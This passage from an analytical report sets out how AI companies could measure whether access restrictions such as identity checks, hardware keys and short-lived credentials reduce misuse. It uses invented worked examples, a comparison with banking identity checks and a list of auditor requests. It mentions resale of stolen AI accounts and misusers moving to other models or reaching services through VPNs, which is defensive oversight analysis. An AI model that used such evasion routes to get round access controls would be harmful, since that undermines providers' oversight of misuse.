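Several other measures respond much faster than the number of serious incidents, and each bears on a particular input to the estimate.

| Measure | What it checks | Expected movement if the restriction works | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-market price of a working account | Cost of getting in | Price rises while sales fall | Price alone also rises with demand |
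| Time to replace a banned account | Length of the gaps in access | Lengthens | A large seller closes for its own reasons |
| Share of banned accounts that had been verified | Pass-through rate | Stays well below the verified share of all accounts | Detection is worse for verified accounts |
| Repeat offenders caught under one identity | Traceability | Jumps at first, then falls | Offenders switch to borrowed names |
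| Misuse found among approved users | Misuse rate of vetted people | Stays near the forecast | Monitoring misses cases |
| Appeals upheld | Harm to honest users | Stays flat | Reviewers become stricter |

The verified share is the most direct of these, but it is misleading if a company asks mainly suspicious users for identification. Verified accounts will then include more misusers than average, and the check will look useless even if it stops most of them. Choosing users at random avoids the problem. Suppose a company asks a random half of 100,000 new users for identification. Over 90 days, it bans 24 people in that half for serious misuse and 40 in the other half. The implied pass-through rate is 60%, although with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. Misusers who fail the check may also open new accounts until they land in the unchecked half. That raises the count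 in the unchecked half and makes the check look better than it is, so the company should try to link accounts belonging to the same person.

Account prices can rise because supply has tightened or because demand has grown, and sales figures help distinguish the two. If the price of an account goes from $30 to $60 and sales fall from 10,000 a month to 6,000, accounts have probably become harder to supply. If sales rise to 14,000 instead, demand has grown. According to SecurityBrief, the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that average marketplace prices for stolen or resold AI credentials had more than doubled this year, while demand for accounts tied to Gemini, Claude and coding tools had risen sharply. The doubling coincides with Anthropic's identity checks, but the rise in demand could explain all of it.

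Google's reports give a figure for only one of the six measures, that price trend. In its May summary, Google says it disables malicious accounts but gives no total. Anthropic publishes bans and appeals but does not separate verified from unverified users. The closest it comes to a figure for approved users is a statement in its September threat report that, apart from one distillation case, it had found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the cases covered. The report collects notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and does not attempt a count. The public could use Fable for little more than two of those months.

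OpenAI publishes less information relevant to access. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers child safety and government requests for user data but gives no total for banned accounts. In the first half of 2026, governments made 620 requests for account details other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. These requests roughly indicate how often investigators use the records that identity checks improve, though most may have nothing to do with dangerous misuse. OpenAI also reports restrictions on EU users' accounts under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, so these figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's ban figures.

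OpenAI's threat reports, like Anthropic's, describe individual cases. When OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian influence operations in October, it did not disclose how many accounts they had used, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, an operation of likely Russian origin that came back to ChatGPT. The number of such returns and the days each took would fill two rows of the table, and OpenAI must already have much of the data.

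### Rule changes as tests

When a restriction starts on a known date, records from before and after that date can be compared. Four changes in 2026 have known start dates, but some are more useful for this comparison than others.

Anthropic's first identity checks, in April, are the hardest to evaluate from outside. The published ban figures cover January to June together, so they combine the three months before the checks began with the three months after. That period also includes the launch of Mythos Preview and the June withdrawal of Fable 5, either of which could have changed who was trying to gain access. Anthropic could look at weekly figures and at which users it asked to verify their identity.

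OpenAI's hardware-key rule took effect for individual security users on 1 September. Organisations were exempt, so they can serve as a comparison group. Biometric Update reported when OpenAI announced the rule that users who do not comply go back to standard access and keep their accounts. OpenAI can therefore check whether its monitors had flagged these users more often than those who registered a key. If so, the rule moved some risky accounts to standard access. If the monitors had flagged both groups about equally often, the rule mostly moved people who did not want to buy a key, although it may still protect the remaining accounts from theft.

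Anthropic loosened a restriction on 6 October, so the estimate to check is of an increase in misuse. Until then, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic added Mythos and two higher tiers at the same time, so if misuse among approved users has risen since, the cause could be the stronger models, the looser filters or the larger number of users. Comparing organisations that received only Defense Access with those that received Red Team Access would help, but Anthropic chose which organisations got each tier, and the two groups differ in other ways.

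The ban on long-lived keys in Defense Access, due on 15 December, is the best test of the four because it has a narrow purpose and its effect can be measured quickly. It is meant to stop thieves from using customers' credentials, and a company can count such thefts within weeks.

### A worked test of the December rule

From 15 December, Defense Access will require customers' software to prove its identity with short-lived credentials instead of the seven-day keys now allowed. The evaluation should count confirmed cases in which an outsider used a customer's credentials, and compare Defense Access customers with ordinary API customers of similar size, in similar industries, who can still use long-lived keys. Customers in the two higher tiers would make a poor comparison group because they already work without API keys and probably suffer too few thefts to show a trend.

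Defense Access began on 6 October, when Anthropic divided the existing programme into tiers. The rule takes effect ten weeks later, so the test compares the ten weeks before the rule with the ten weeks after it. All the counts are invented, and the number of customers in each group stays constant.

| Confirmed credential thefts | 6 October to 14 December | 15 December to 22 February |
|---|---|---|
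| Defense Access customers | 24 | 10 |
| Comparison customers | 100 | 120 |

A simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 58% among Defense customers. But thefts rose by 20% in the comparison group, so without the rule Defense customers might have expected 28.8. With $D$ for the Defense counts, $C$ for the comparison counts, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the reduction is:

$$1 - \frac{D_1 / D_0}{C_1 / C_0} = 1 - \frac{10/24}{120/100} \approx 65\%$$

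The 95% interval runs from 24% to 84%, which is wide but excludes zero. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that thefts in both groups would have changed by the same proportion if Anthropic had done nothing. The company can test that assumption by applying the formula as if the rule had begun on 10 November, halfway through the first ten weeks. If the result is also a large reduction, the groups were already diverging and the 65% estimate is unreliable.

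Some customers will probably make the change early, because Anthropic already recommends it. That would lower the count before 15 December and make the rule seem less effective than it is. A login that fake websites cannot capture also becomes compulsory that day, so the company should record whether each thief used a key or a login. Otherwise it can estimate only the combined effect of the two changes.

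The test suggests that the rule prevented about 19 thefts from Defense customers. Some of those thieves may have stolen ordinary Claude keys instead, and those thefts would be counted in the comparison group. If they account for ten of the group's 120 later thefts, the corrected reduction is 62%. The bias is small here because the comparison group is large. Ordinary keys also come with the public filters, which limit what a thief gains from them.

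Thieves switching to another company's model matters more. If 60% of them switched, and the other model was 80% as useful to them, the rule prevented 52% of the harm those 19 thefts would have done, equivalent to about ten thefts. The reduction in harm falls from 65% to 34%.

Anthropic cannot see in its own logs when people switch to other models. OpenAI has seen signs of such switching, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Companies could measure switching by sharing technical traces of the accounts they ban and counting how many reappear elsewhere within a month. This count would be a lower limit, since someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no trace with any provider. If sellers who stock accounts from several companies saw their sales shift from Claude to its rivals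 just after the restriction began, that would also suggest that buyers had switched.

Displacement is not always complete, even where a substitute is easy to get. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of likely Chinese origin that reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, although Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT.

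Adjusting for displacement can also count it twice, because the added chance of success already measures what a misuser gains over the best substitute. Analysts should therefore use the 65% to check the pass-through rate, and use evidence about people who moved elsewhere to check the added chance of success. Putting the 34% into the pass-through rate while leaving the added chance of success unchanged would subtract the substitute's effect twice.

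### What banks have learned from identity checks

Banks have dealt with this problem for far longer. US law has required them to keep records and report large cash transactions since 1970, and international standards have called for customer identification since 1990. If identity checks reliably kept criminals out, there should be evidence of it in banking by now.

Published estimates of how much criminal money authorities recover are discouragingly low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes*, estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of laundered money, and probably around 0.2%, or about $3 billion of the $1.6 trillion it estimated was laundered in 2009. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, estimated that EU authorities provisionally seized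 or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and finally confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs firms more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

These estimates all divide the money recovered by the money criminals are thought to make. Authorities can count recovered money reasonably well, but they have to piece together criminal proceeds from studies of drug sales, fraud and other crimes. The UN office's range for those proceeds ran from 2.3% to 5.5% of world output, so the interception rate can vary by a factor of more than two depending on which figure is used. Europol's result also changes by a factor of two depending on whether seizures or final confiscations are counted. The estimated rates of 0.2% and 2% would still be low under either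 choice.

The fraction is also a poor measure of identity checks because police seize a good deal of money through ordinary investigations, without help from a bank's checks, and this makes the checks look more effective. Defenders of the rules reply that the fraction also leaves out the rules' main benefits, which are the crimes people abandon when they cannot move the money and the cases investigators solve with bank records.

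The reply is sound, but a benefit missing from the statistics could be large or small, and the fee that launderers charge would help to show which. Suppose a gang earns $100 million, pays launderers 10% and loses 0.2% to seizures. The fee costs it $10 million and the seizures $200,000, so the rules could impose a substantial cost on crime while intercepting almost nothing. If competition between launderers pushed the fee down to 1%, the deterrence argument would be much weaker. The price of a verified AI account is worth tracking for the same reason.

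Following the banking model, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that research institutions vouch for scientists who use biological AI tools and that providers watch for behaviour that does not fit the declared research. They expect the scheme to discourage misuse through accountability and traceability, benefits that banking's interception figures leave out. Anyone who adopts it should plan from the start to measure these benefits.

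An AI company has a clear advantage over a bank because it can read requests, unless a customer is exempt from retention, whereas a bank sees a payment and has to guess its purpose. But a launderer has to keep moving money through the system, while someone who needs a few answers can finish before anyone notices. Banking's 0.2% is a reason to doubt any company that assumes a low pass-through rate for organised criminals without having tested it, but these differences mean it can't justify setting the rate at 99.8%.

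### What an auditor should ask for

Outside reviewers already have some ways in. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and opens them to review by independent external parties. The EU has designated ChatGPT for stricter supervision, which requires OpenAI to assess risks to public security, among others, and gives the European Commission powers to investigate, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. An auditor checking an access restriction should ask for:

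- The estimate as it stood before the restriction began, with a forecast for each measure. A forecast written afterwards can be made to fit anything.
- Weekly bans, divided by reason, access tier and whether the company had verified the user, with the dates of every change to rules or detection systems.
- The results of covert tests, test purchases and staged misuse, including the failures, so that the auditor can work out what share of abuse the company detects.
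- The company's check of names on a sample of banned verified accounts, repeated on a sample that the auditor chooses.
- Separate figures for customers exempt from data retention, where a clean record means least.
- Refused applications and successful appeals, to show what the restriction costs honest users.

The company should also write down in advance which results would lead it to revise its estimate. It should revise the estimate if it forecast a 20% reduction in theft and measured 65%, or forecast 65% and measured 20%. A rise in the number of bans isn't a good enough reason unless the company also knows how much its detection improved.

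For the invented company, the most important result is a single confirmed case of misuse by an approved person. The company had considered misuse rates of 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 approved people a year equally likely. With 40,000 approved people and monitoring that catches 30% of cases, the chance of catching at least one case in a year is about 1%, 11% and 70% at those rates. If the company does catch one, the probability of the highest rate rises from 33% to 85%. With the criminals' pass-through rate at 60%, the tier would then be expected to cause 0.04 more serious incidents a year than the open API, whereas the company had expected it to prevent 0.16. One case would be enough reason for the company to cut the number of people with looser filters, or tighten those filters, while it investigates.
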